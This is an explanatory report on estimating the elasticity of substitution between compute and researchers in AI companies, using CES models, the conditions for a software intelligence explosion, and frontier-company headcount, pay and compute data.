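# Substitution between compute and labour in AI research: estimates from frontier-company headcount

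## Compute, researchers and the elasticity of substitution

Companies that build large AI models also research how to build better ones, using two main inputs, cognitive labour and compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking needed to choose problems, design and code experiments, and interpret the results. Compute is the processing time the experiments use on specialised chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily a firm can replace one input with another. In AI research, it describes how far extra cognitive labour can make up for a shortage of compute, or the reverse.

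The measure has drawn attention because AI systems now do some of the thinking in AI research. Anthropic's model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work and has some part in more than 90 per cent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a news article on figures that the company published. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of a model on the chips it already has, so the supply of cognitive labour could grow very fast while the supply of chips grows slowly. AI progress could speed up a great deal without new hardware if thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise the stock of chips available for experiments would hold it back.

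### What goes into an experiment

A comparison of optimisers is a fair example of ordinary AI research. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, during training. Most developers of language models have long used one called AdamW, although a series of papers had claimed that rivals trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW against ten alternatives. They trained models of four sizes, from about 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. Every optimiser has settings, and badly chosen settings can make a good optimiser look bad. So for models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted the settings one at a time, kept whatever worked best, and repeated the process until no change helped. For the largest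 models, they extrapolated from the settings that had worked at smaller sizes.

Much of the rival optimisers' advantage over AdamW came from badly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-parameter model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the lead of the best ones shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of two optimisers could also reverse late in training, so a fair comparison had to run to the end.

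The labour consisted of suspecting that the earlier comparisons were unfair and working out a fair one. For compute, the team used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which it estimated were equivalent to about 12 of Nvidia's H100s, a very small cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies.

One can read the study as evidence that careful thinking by researchers can save compute. The team doubled AdamW's speed by checking a setting that others had copied, and the check needed only small models. The team also extrapolated settings instead of running a full search at the largest size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the general possibility that a company with more labour needs fewer experiments, because it can design them more carefully, select them better and work out many details at small scale.

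The same results also support the opposite intuition, that ideas must eventually be tested with a lot of compute. Someone who had stopped at 130 million parameters would have expected a gain of up to 1.4 times, but the gain was smaller at 1.2 billion. The leading companies train models far larger than that. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed past advances in algorithms and found that the largest ones could not just be scaled up from small versions. Their inventors had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. This history is limited evidence, though, because those inventors worked while compute was growing quickly and probably had little reason to find out how far they could get without it.

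Both intuitions are right up to a point. Companies could surely waste fewer experiments, but they could hardly do without experiments altogether. The disagreement is about how far they can reduce the number of experiments they need.

### Which compute?

In most writing on AI, "compute" without an adjective means training compute, the computing power used for the final training runs of released models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) traces this usage to scaling laws, which link more training compute to more capable models. Research compute, which some authors call experimental compute, is the computing power that companies use for experiments. Inference compute is used to run trained models, whether they answer customers' questions or do research inside the company.

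Final training runs take up a small part of what companies spend on development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Training compute and total development compute can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but probably more compute overall when experiments are included.

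Sources label compute spending inconsistently, which makes estimation difficult. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over several years. Yet Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs cost only about $500 million. Most of the $3 billion reported as training compute must therefore have paid for experiments and other preparatory work.

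Once AI systems do research, inference compute also counts as labour in Whitfill and Wu's model. The total supply of cognitive labour is the human researchers plus however many AI researchers the company can run on its inference chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to decide how many to use for AI researchers and how many for experiments. The balance is already shifting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's definition of research compute evidently includes some chips that Whitfill and Wu would count as labour.

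### Defining the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. If σ is constant at 2, the firm would use four times as much compute per researcher, and compute would take a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, the firm would use only about 41 per cent more compute per researcher, and compute's share would shrink. If σ is 1, compute per researcher would double, which exactly offsets the fall in price and leaves the budget shares unchanged. Because σ links prices to quantities, it can in principle be estimated from company data.

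Two inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, the scarcer input limits what the firm can produce.

This elasticity is easy to confuse with the one between AI systems and human workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing economies, uses values from 0.8 to 1.6 for the latter. The two elasticities can have very different values, because an AI system might replace a human researcher perfectly and the thinking of either might still be worth little without chips to run experiments on.

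To get from σ to a prediction about research output one needs a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, so named because σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) expresses the elasticity in another form, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is negative when the inputs are complements and positive when they are substitutes. The literature uses both measures. Whitfill and Wu report σ, while Tom Davidson uses ρ in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note with nearly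 the same title as their paper. When σ equals 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches Y = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). This is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input keeps a constant share of cost.

### A hundred times the labour

In this example, the weights are equal (γ = 1/2) and both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Labour then rises to 100, as might happen if a company put a large number of AI researchers to work, while compute stays at 1.

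With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour with compute held fixed does not quite double output. Here ρ is −1, so the labour term is half of 1/100, or 0.005, and the compute term is still 0.5. Their sum is 0.505, and raising it to the power −1 gives an output of 1.98. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), output is the square root of 100, which is 10. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the labour term is half of 10, or 5, and the compute term is again 0.5. Their sum is 5.5, and squaring it gives an output of about 30.

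| σ | ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

Output has a ceiling when ρ is below zero, because L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains in the limit, so output approaches γ^(1/ρ) times K. With equal weights and ρ at −1, that is twice K. Adding compute is the only way to raise the ceiling, and doubling compute doubles it. The height of the ceiling also depends on γ. At σ = 0.5, it would be about 1.4 times K if γ were 0.7, and about 3.3 times K if γ were 0.3.

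When compute and labour are complements, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a limit, but that limit may be far away. At σ = 0.83, the first hundredfold increase in labour raises output sixfold, and even a millionfold increase leaves it short of the limit of 32. Over the next few years, the difference between 0.5 and 0.83 may therefore matter more than the difference between 0.83 and 1, even though the inputs are complements at both 0.5 and 0.83 and 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case. If labour grows for long enough, the difference between 0.83 and 1 matters more. Whether a speed-up of any given size would then feed on itself also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

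In the substitutes case, if compute in the last row is set to zero with labour at 100, the formula still gives an output of 25. This implies that researchers could improve AI models without running anything, which few people believe. A σ of 2 might describe how companies behave over the range of input mixes they have tried, but still be badly misleading about a world with a million times the labour. The same caution applies to a low σ.

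### How the question arose

Economists had estimated σ between compute and scientists before anyone linked it to a compute bottleneck. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) did so to check its assumption that σ equals 1. The present debate began when researchers at Epoch AI objected, informally at first, to the idea that AI systems could set off runaway progress by improving software alone. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* later argued in writing that research needs data from experiments as well as cognitive effort, and that if the two are complements, any acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. It also acknowledged that no good estimate of the complementarity existed, and used a figure from manufacturing instead. Davidson then set out the objection in full, with the CES formula and its ceilings, and explained why he doubted it. Whitfill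 and Wu estimated σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using two versions of the model. When the input is research compute, compute and labour come out as substitutes. When the input is instead the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models that the same compute could run, experiments and labour come out as strong complements. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

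## When AI research could speed itself up with fixed compute

The CES formula relates research output to compute and labour, but it doesn't specify how much that output improves algorithms, or whether better algorithms make further research easier. Whitfill and Wu add a law of motion, an equation for how fast algorithms improve. They use it to work out when AI systems that do research could cause runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. Much of the literature calls this a software intelligence explosion.

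### The law of motion

The equation is

Ȧ = θA^φ F(K_res, L)^λ

A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises. F is the CES function, which combines research compute (K_res) and cognitive labour (L) into research effort. The constant θ (theta) only sets the scale.

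The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects how much researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. At λ = 0.8, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by 74 per cent.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the next improvement. With constant research effort, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ/A, is proportional to A^(φ − 1). At φ = 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort. At φ = 0.4, for example, the growth rate falls by about a third each time efficiency doubles.

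Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Labour becomes

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A appears here because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Take a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough inference chips for 10,000 AI ones. It has 11,000 researchers in all, and if A doubles it has 21,000 without buying a chip. They improve the algorithms further, which makes room for still more researchers.

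This exercise holds human staff, research compute and inference compute fixed. Adding the AI researchers would speed up research, perhaps a lot, but an explosion requires growth in A to keep accelerating on its own after that.

### Deriving the three conditions

As A grows, the human staff become a negligible part of the workforce, so L grows in proportion to A. The outcome then depends on how much the extra labour raises research effort.

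If σ is below 1, the fixed research compute puts a ceiling on research effort, F. Near that ceiling F is nearly constant, and only A^φ still changes. If σ equals 1, F grows in proportion to L^(1 − γ), and therefore to A^(1 − γ). Raising that to the power λ and multiplying by A^φ gives A^(φ + (1 − γ)λ). If σ is above 1, the labour term eventually becomes much larger than the compute term and F grows in proportion to A, which gives A^(φ + λ).

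In all three cases the law of motion reduces to Ȧ = kA^p, where k is a constant and p is the exponent just derived. The growth rate is kA^(p − 1), which rises with A only if p is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, the doublings get shorter and their lengths add up to a finite total, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

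The table works through the conditions with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Value of p | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4 | 42 years |
| 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 | 3.5 years |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 months |

Only a σ above 1 produces an explosion here, and it would be complete in under eight years. But the Cobb-Douglas result is sensitive to γ, the weight on compute. Lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises p to 1.04, just high enough for growth to accelerate.

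When σ is above 1 and φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), exceeding 1. Whitfill and Wu report that earlier work found this possible, on mixed evidence. Forethought has used the Cobb-Douglas condition. In *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, a page from the Effective Altruism Forum, where Whitfill and Wu had posted a version of their paper, Davidson says that Forethought started with the condition that ignores compute and then adjusted for it. Davidson thinks the stricter condition is more likely than not to hold.

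### Why φ above 1 is hard to believe

If compute and labour are complements, an intelligence explosion with fixed compute requires φ to be above 1. In that case, even without automated researchers, a fixed team of humans with a fixed set of computers would make larger percentage gains every year, because each discovery would make the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu call this fairly implausible, though not impossible.

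According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to sustain steady growth, which implies a φ well below 1. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms have also not found a φ high enough for acceleration without other feedback loops. In this model, a σ below 1 therefore nearly rules out a software intelligence explosion.

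A large one-off gain is still possible. At ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.7), Forethought puts the maximum speed-up of software progress at about six times. Under the law of motion, that faster pace would then fade as ideas got harder to find.

### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper too

Efficiency appears in the labour term of Whitfill and Wu's equation but not in the compute term. In their model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on its inference chips, while its research chips run the same experiments as before. Davidson objected that a company that finds a way to train models with half the compute can also train twice as many experimental models. Doubling efficiency would then double both inputs, so neither would become a bottleneck.

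The amended equation, leaving out constants and the human staff, is

Ȧ = A^φ F(A × K_res, A × K_inf)^λ

Whitfill and Wu's F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. A therefore factors out of the function, and p is φ + λ. With the values in the table, p would be 1.2 even at σ = 0.5. Davidson wrote the condition for an explosion as φ > 0, which is equivalent to p > 1 when λ is 1. When A factors out this way, an explosion with σ below 1 is possible even if a human team could not produce one unaided.

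In *All of Parker_Whitfill's Comments + Replies*, Whitfill accepted the point on the assumption that the same algorithmic progress makes both inference and experiments more efficient. Whitfill thought this assumption was reasonable but deserved discussion. The change also alters the regression used to estimate σ from company data.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, doubted that the two kinds of efficiency would improve equally fast and expected smaller gains for experiments. Someone else thought that the compute needed to test small changes to architecture or data should fall as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, provided that algorithms improve at both small and large scales. But most experiments are training runs, whereas AIs doing research use compute mainly for inference, and a trick that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed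 to train one.

Davidson agreed that the two need not match and proposed a model with two efficiencies, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for cognitive labour, each with its own φ. Whitfill solved it for a common λ and a common σ. If σ is above 1, the faster-growing efficiency dominates, so an explosion requires only that φ_exp + λ or φ_cog + λ exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing efficiency limits the other. In Davidson's restatement, cognitive efficiency then explodes if both sums exceed 1, or if φ_cog alone exceeds 1, which is the same implausible case as before.

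Suppose φ_cog is 0.4, φ_exp is 0.1 and λ is 0.8. Then φ_cog + λ is 1.2 for labour and φ_exp + λ is 0.9 for experiments. There is an explosion if σ is above 1 but not if it is below, because experimental efficiency does not grow fast enough. If φ_exp is 0.3 instead, both sums exceed 1 and there is an explosion at any σ. The elasticity matters only when one kind of efficiency could explode and the other could not. Whitfill said this conclusion changed their own view. These conditions cover only growth that reaches infinity in finite time. If φ_cog and φ_exp + λ both equal 1, experimental efficiency grows exponentially, and the growth rate of cognitive efficiency itself rises exponentially.

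The strength of the objection depends on whether experimental efficiency would keep up. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, has improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. The compute needed for small pretraining experiments has therefore fallen more slowly than the compute needed for large runs. This counts against assuming a single efficiency for both, but the revised condition only requires φ_exp + λ to exceed 1, and slower past growth in experimental efficiency does not show that this condition fails.

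Davidson's equation could also count the same benefit twice. When algorithms improved in the past, researchers needed less compute to run their experiments. An estimate of φ from a history that measures research compute in raw processing power already includes some of that benefit, so it needs adjusting before it is used in the equation.

### Experiments that grow with the largest models

Davidson's argument depends on what counts as an experiment. In the alternative version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the input is the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which they assume is proportional to K_res/K_tra, where K_tra is training compute. If better algorithms multiply both K_res and K_tra by A, the ratio doesn't change.

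Suppose a company has 30 units of research compute and its largest model takes 10 units to train, so it can run three full-size experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could train the same model with 5 units and run six full-size experiments. But it will probably spend 10 units on its next model, as before, and get a better one. A full-size test of an idea for that better model also takes 10 units, so the company can still run only three. With σ below 1, the fixed number of experiments caps research effort, and an explosion again requires φ above 1.

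Whitfill suggested that the company could avoid this problem by no longer enlarging its models in this sense. It would hold the capability of its largest model constant while the compute needed to train it fell, so the same chips could run more and more experiments at that level. Whitfill wanted to think further about this. Davidson agreed that a company could do it, at least for a while. It would accumulate very efficient algorithms and a huge workforce of AI researchers, and could later use both to build a more capable model.

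The plan is coherent, but it requires the frozen model to be good enough already to do the research. Discoveries made at the frozen level must also remain useful when the company moves beyond it. They may not, since the advantage of other optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew. A company with competitors also might not be willing to hold back its best model for long.

Better extrapolation from small experiments would also help. Whitfill and Wu multiply the number of experiments by a factor x, which is 1,000 for a company that can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of full size. A fixed x, however large, does not change the conditions. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, x would rise with A and raise the ceiling on research effort.

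### Can AI systems replace every researcher?

The labour equation adds AI researchers to human ones as if they were interchangeable. In the forum discussion, Whitfill said the analysis is about what happens after an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Before that point, effective labour depends in an unknown way on the number of humans, the number of AI systems and how good those systems are.

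Any essential task that only humans can do would eventually limit everything else. With a fixed human staff, labour would have a ceiling however many AI systems the company ran, and even a σ above 1 between labour and compute would not produce an explosion in the original model. A milder possibility, which Whitfill offered as an example, combines the two kinds of researcher in Cobb-Douglas form:

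L = H^α × (A × K_inf / c)^(1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. For σ above 1, the condition for an explosion becomes φ + (1 − α)λ > 1. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, AI systems must be able to do more than three quarters of the tasks. If compute and labour are combined in Cobb-Douglas form, the exponent also includes labour's share, 1 − γ, and becomes φ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)λ. At γ = 0.2, replacing humans completely gives 1.04, just enough for an explosion. Leaving a tenth of the tasks to humans lowers it to 0.98.

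The Cobb-Douglas form is generous because it lets abundant AI labour make up for scarce human labour without limit. Charlie Harrison pointed out that it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, and recommended a 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues that allows for lower elasticities. Whitfill agreed but had no firm view on which form is right.

Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude leads at 26 per cent, which suggests that full replacement was still some way off in 2026. This share does not measure 1 − α, because an AI model may be able to do work that people still lead. The assumption of full replacement is best read as applying to a later date, and the model used here gives little indication of how long it would take to get there.

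Whitfill and Wu also assume that all labour is of equal quality. Another forum commenter asked whether faster or more capable researchers might substitute for compute even if more researchers could not, and Whitfill accepted that the model left this out. The omission may be serious. A company cannot hire a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than its present staff, so past hiring is weak evidence of what such a researcher could do with a fixed number of experiments.

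### One number for all algorithmic progress

In the equations, A is the quality of the algorithms. It also determines how many AI researchers can run on a chip and, in Davidson's version, how many experiments can. An explosion in A most directly means an explosion in the number of copies of an AI researcher a company can run. Whitfill and Wu note that this leads to an explosion in intelligence only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute does. One forum commenter thought an explosion in speed and efficiency plausible, but an explosion in intelligence from software alone less likely.

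AI systems may also improve some parts of an algorithm much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary steps, where total compute is the sum of what each step uses. Suppose each step uses 1 unit, and AI researchers make only one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Further work on the improved step can save at most another 0.01 units. Some parts are also near a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

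The authors expect AI systems to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making inference faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes a lot. They distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy pays for. Progress in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate for some time while the models improved only slowly at other work.

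### How an acceleration could run out

The three conditions describe what happens in the limit, and growth can behave quite differently before then. To cover any point in time, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test, which is whether a one per cent rise in A raises Ȧ by more than one per cent. In Whitfill and Wu's original model, once AI systems do nearly all the research, a one per cent rise in A raises Ȧ by φ + λs per cent, where s is the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more labour. As labour grows, s tends to 0 if compute and labour are complements and to 1 if they are substitutes, and it stays at 1 − γ in the Cobb-Douglas case.

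With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, growth accelerates only while s is above 0.75. If σ = 2, with equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, s starts at 0.5. Growth therefore slows at first, by about a fifth in total, and begins to accelerate only once labour has grown ninefold, though the arrival of AI researchers might provide that increase at once. If the inputs are instead complements, with σ = 0.83 and γ = 0.2, s starts at 0.8. Growth then accelerates until labour has grown about fourfold, and slows permanently after that. The growth rate peaks only about 3 per cent above its starting level, so the acceleration might well go unnoticed.

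Both examples hold σ constant, as the CES formula requires. Whitfill conceded in the forum discussion that σ might change over time, and that if it fell, an explosion could start and then die out once σ dropped below 1. The worry seems natural, because a company short of compute would presumably start with the easiest ways to save it, and might have used those up after a thousandfold increase in labour.

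Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the elasticities are constant, and they regard even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration as notable. In principle, researchers can apply their test to current data without knowing σ. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI models' abilities, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is around 9 per cent and rising.

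## Company data on headcount, pay and compute

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu estimate it from figures that outsiders can observe at least roughly. For their four companies, they gathered data on headcount, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024.

Many of the figures are estimates and some are guesses. The estimate of σ depends only on proportional changes, so a staff count that is always double the true number does not affect it. Errors that grow or shrink as pay rises relative to the price of compute do bias it. Because that ratio has climbed steeply over the years, almost any error that trends over time will bias the estimate.

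### The companies and years covered

Each observation in the panel is one company in one year. The stated coverage is 2014–2024 for DeepMind, 2016–2024 for OpenAI, 2022–2024 for Anthropic and 2023–2024 for DeepSeek, which makes 25 observations, but the main results table reports 27.

Whitfill and Wu do not explain the two extra rows, but the sample sizes in their robustness checks help identify them. The check on DeepMind alone has the expected 11 rows, so neither extra row is DeepMind's. Leaving out 2024 removes four rows, one per company, so neither is from 2024. The check that starts in 2020 has 16 rows, one more than the stated coverage gives, so one extra row is from between 2020 and 2023 and the other is from before 2020. Apart from DeepMind, only OpenAI existed before 2020, and it started in December 2015, so the earlier row is probably OpenAI in 2015. The later row is probably Anthropic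 in 2021, its first year.

If so, neither row is reliable, since a company a few weeks or months old has little staff or compute to measure. The OpenAI row would also lie near one end of the price range, where a single point most affects a fitted line. In any case, DeepMind and OpenAI account for at least 20 of the panel's 27 rows.

### Where the numbers come from

The headcount data come from PitchBook, a market-research firm whose staff counts are available about once a year. The counts include all employees, from researchers to sales staff.

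The best evidence on pay comes from company accounts, which cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, its early years as a nonprofit. For these rows, about half the total, Whitfill and Wu divided total spending on staff by headcount to get average pay. For the rest, including every row for Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated the salary of a level III research scientist from job advertisements, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor, levels.fyi and BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment site. They then assumed that salary makes up 40 per cent of total pay.

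The exact percentage does not matter as long as it stays the same. It may have changed, because employees often receive part of their pay in shares, and these companies have risen enormously in value. A change of method also weakens OpenAI's pay figures, which switch after 2018 from an average over all staff to an estimate for one grade of researcher. Suppose the new method gives a figure 50 per cent higher for the same workforce, and actual pay rises 20-fold relative to the price of compute. The data would show a 30-fold rise, and a true σ of 2.5 would be estimated as 2.2, which is too low but still implies that compute and labour are substitutes.

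Whitfill and Wu took the price of compute from Epoch AI's data on what cloud providers charge to rent chips. They matched each company with its provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and with the chips it probably used each year, such as Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and H100 in 2024. They divided the rental price by the chip's speed to get a price per operation, so a faster chip at the same rental price counts as cheaper compute. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

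AI companies rarely pay the advertised rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's effective price in 2024 at about $1.95, with a range of $1.50 to $2.50, because Anthropic probably got discounts for long contracts and also used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. An error of that size is small compared with a 20-fold change. But discounts probably grew as the companies did. If so, compute prices fell faster than the data show, and the measured σ is slightly too high.

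The training compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's listed models by release year, and repeated the previous year's figure when a company released no major model. They assumed research compute was a fixed third of the resulting figure.

In the rows that use company accounts, headcount is the denominator of both compute per employee and average pay. If PitchBook's count for some year is 10 per cent too high, both come out about 9 per cent too low. Such an error moves a data point along a line with a slope of 1, so random errors in headcount pull the measured σ towards 1, whatever its true value.

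### Rival counts of the same staff

Jeffrey Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, combined headcount figures from PitchBook and similar firms with company statements and press reports. A typical press figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, when journalists reported that more than 700 of its 770 employees had threatened to leave. Market-research firms do not always disclose their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles and surveying companies. Epoch AI relies on company disclosures and press reports.

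| Company | Heninger's count, 2025 | Yearly growth, Heninger | Yearly growth, Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4 times | 3 times |
| DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4 times | – |

Heninger calculated both sets of growth rates. For OpenAI, the press and market-research headcounts match until the end of 2023, after which the press figures are about half as large. For Anthropic, the press figures show faster growth because they started lower and have been catching up. On Heninger's figures, OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind in headcount by the autumn of 2025, but Epoch AI (2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as still well behind DeepMind.

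Heninger could not explain the gap. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against the higher numbers. Part of the gap may come from how staff are defined. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff and leaves out workers such as part-time data contractors, according to *AI companies*, its description of its database. A count based on LinkedIn profiles could easily include some of these workers.

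The gap between the two kinds of headcount affects Whitfill and Wu's estimate less than its size suggests. For OpenAI, the gap opens only after 2023, so it affects only the 2024 row in their panel. For Anthropic, the counts differed earlier, but the company has only a few rows. Anyone who extends the panel to 2025 and 2026 will have to choose between the two series. Heninger's series agrees with Whitfill and Wu's counts for DeepMind, but it is only partly independent evidence because half of its DeepMind data points come from them.

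Timing adds to the uncertainty. Some sources give only the year of a count, and Heninger found that moving such counts within the year could change a growth rate by 0.4, for example from 2.0 to 2.4 times a year. Epoch AI warns that a staff count in the press may be months old when it is published. If a company's headcount doubles every year, a figure six months out of date is about 30 per cent too low. When Epoch AI has no current figure, it assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

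Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, allows a rough check of Heninger's market-research headcount trend. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year before. Revenue was about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the twelve months ended in September, the total of $35 billion implies roughly 5,300 employees. Heninger's trend, 2,300 employees growing 2.4 times a year, predicts about 5,500 for the same month, so it has held up well for Anthropic, at least. However, the company may have divided by its average staff over the year, in which case it had more employees by the end.

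### Staff who do no research

Even an accurate headcount would not measure research labour, because PitchBook does not separate researchers from other staff. OpenAI, for example, began as a research laboratory but now sells products to a mass market, which requires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this causes no bias if the ratio of research to other staff does not change. The ratio can differ between companies, because their regression gives each company its own constant, but it must stay the same within each company over time.

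Using total headcount underestimates σ if the research share of staff falls while pay rises relative to the price of compute. Suppose the share falls from 80 to 40 per cent while this relative pay rises 20-fold. Research staff then grow by half the factor that total staff do, so research compute per researcher grows by twice the measured factor. Between two dates, σ is the logarithm of the growth in compute per worker divided by the logarithm of the growth in relative pay, so the missing factor of 2 adds ln 2 / ln 20, or 0.23. A company with a measured σ of 2.5 would have a true σ of 2.73.

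The correction does not depend on the level of σ, so it matters most when σ is close to 1. It would raise a measured σ of 0.9 to 1.13, which would imply that compute and labour are substitutes rather than complements.

The calculation assumes that the data record researchers' pay correctly, but rows based on company accounts record average pay, which also changes with the mix of staff. If other staff earn half as much as researchers, average pay starts at 90 per cent of a researcher's pay and ends at 70 per cent. Researchers' pay would then have risen almost 26-fold relative to the price of compute, instead of 20-fold. With both corrections, the measured σ of 2.5 becomes 2.52 because the two errors nearly cancel, but a measured σ of 0.9 becomes 1.04.

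The bias from research staff is probably modest in the raw-compute version of the model, and it probably makes compute and labour look less substitutable than they are. Its size depends on a staff breakdown that outsiders do not have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. Meanwhile, the daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* could show how the mix of new roles is changing, although vacancies only indirectly indicate who already works there.

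### Compute missing from the model list

The compute data look worse. A reader in the paper's forum discussion calculated that, by Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of research compute, which would cost some $30 million. OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024, more than 30 times as much.

The shortfall is unsurprising, since a list of released models leaves out whatever a company trained but never released. Because the total is far too small, a figure calculated as a third of it is also far too small.

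Whitfill replied with some algebra. Let q be the factor by which true research compute exceeds the figure in the data, K. True research compute is then qK, and the relation between compute and prices becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) − ln q

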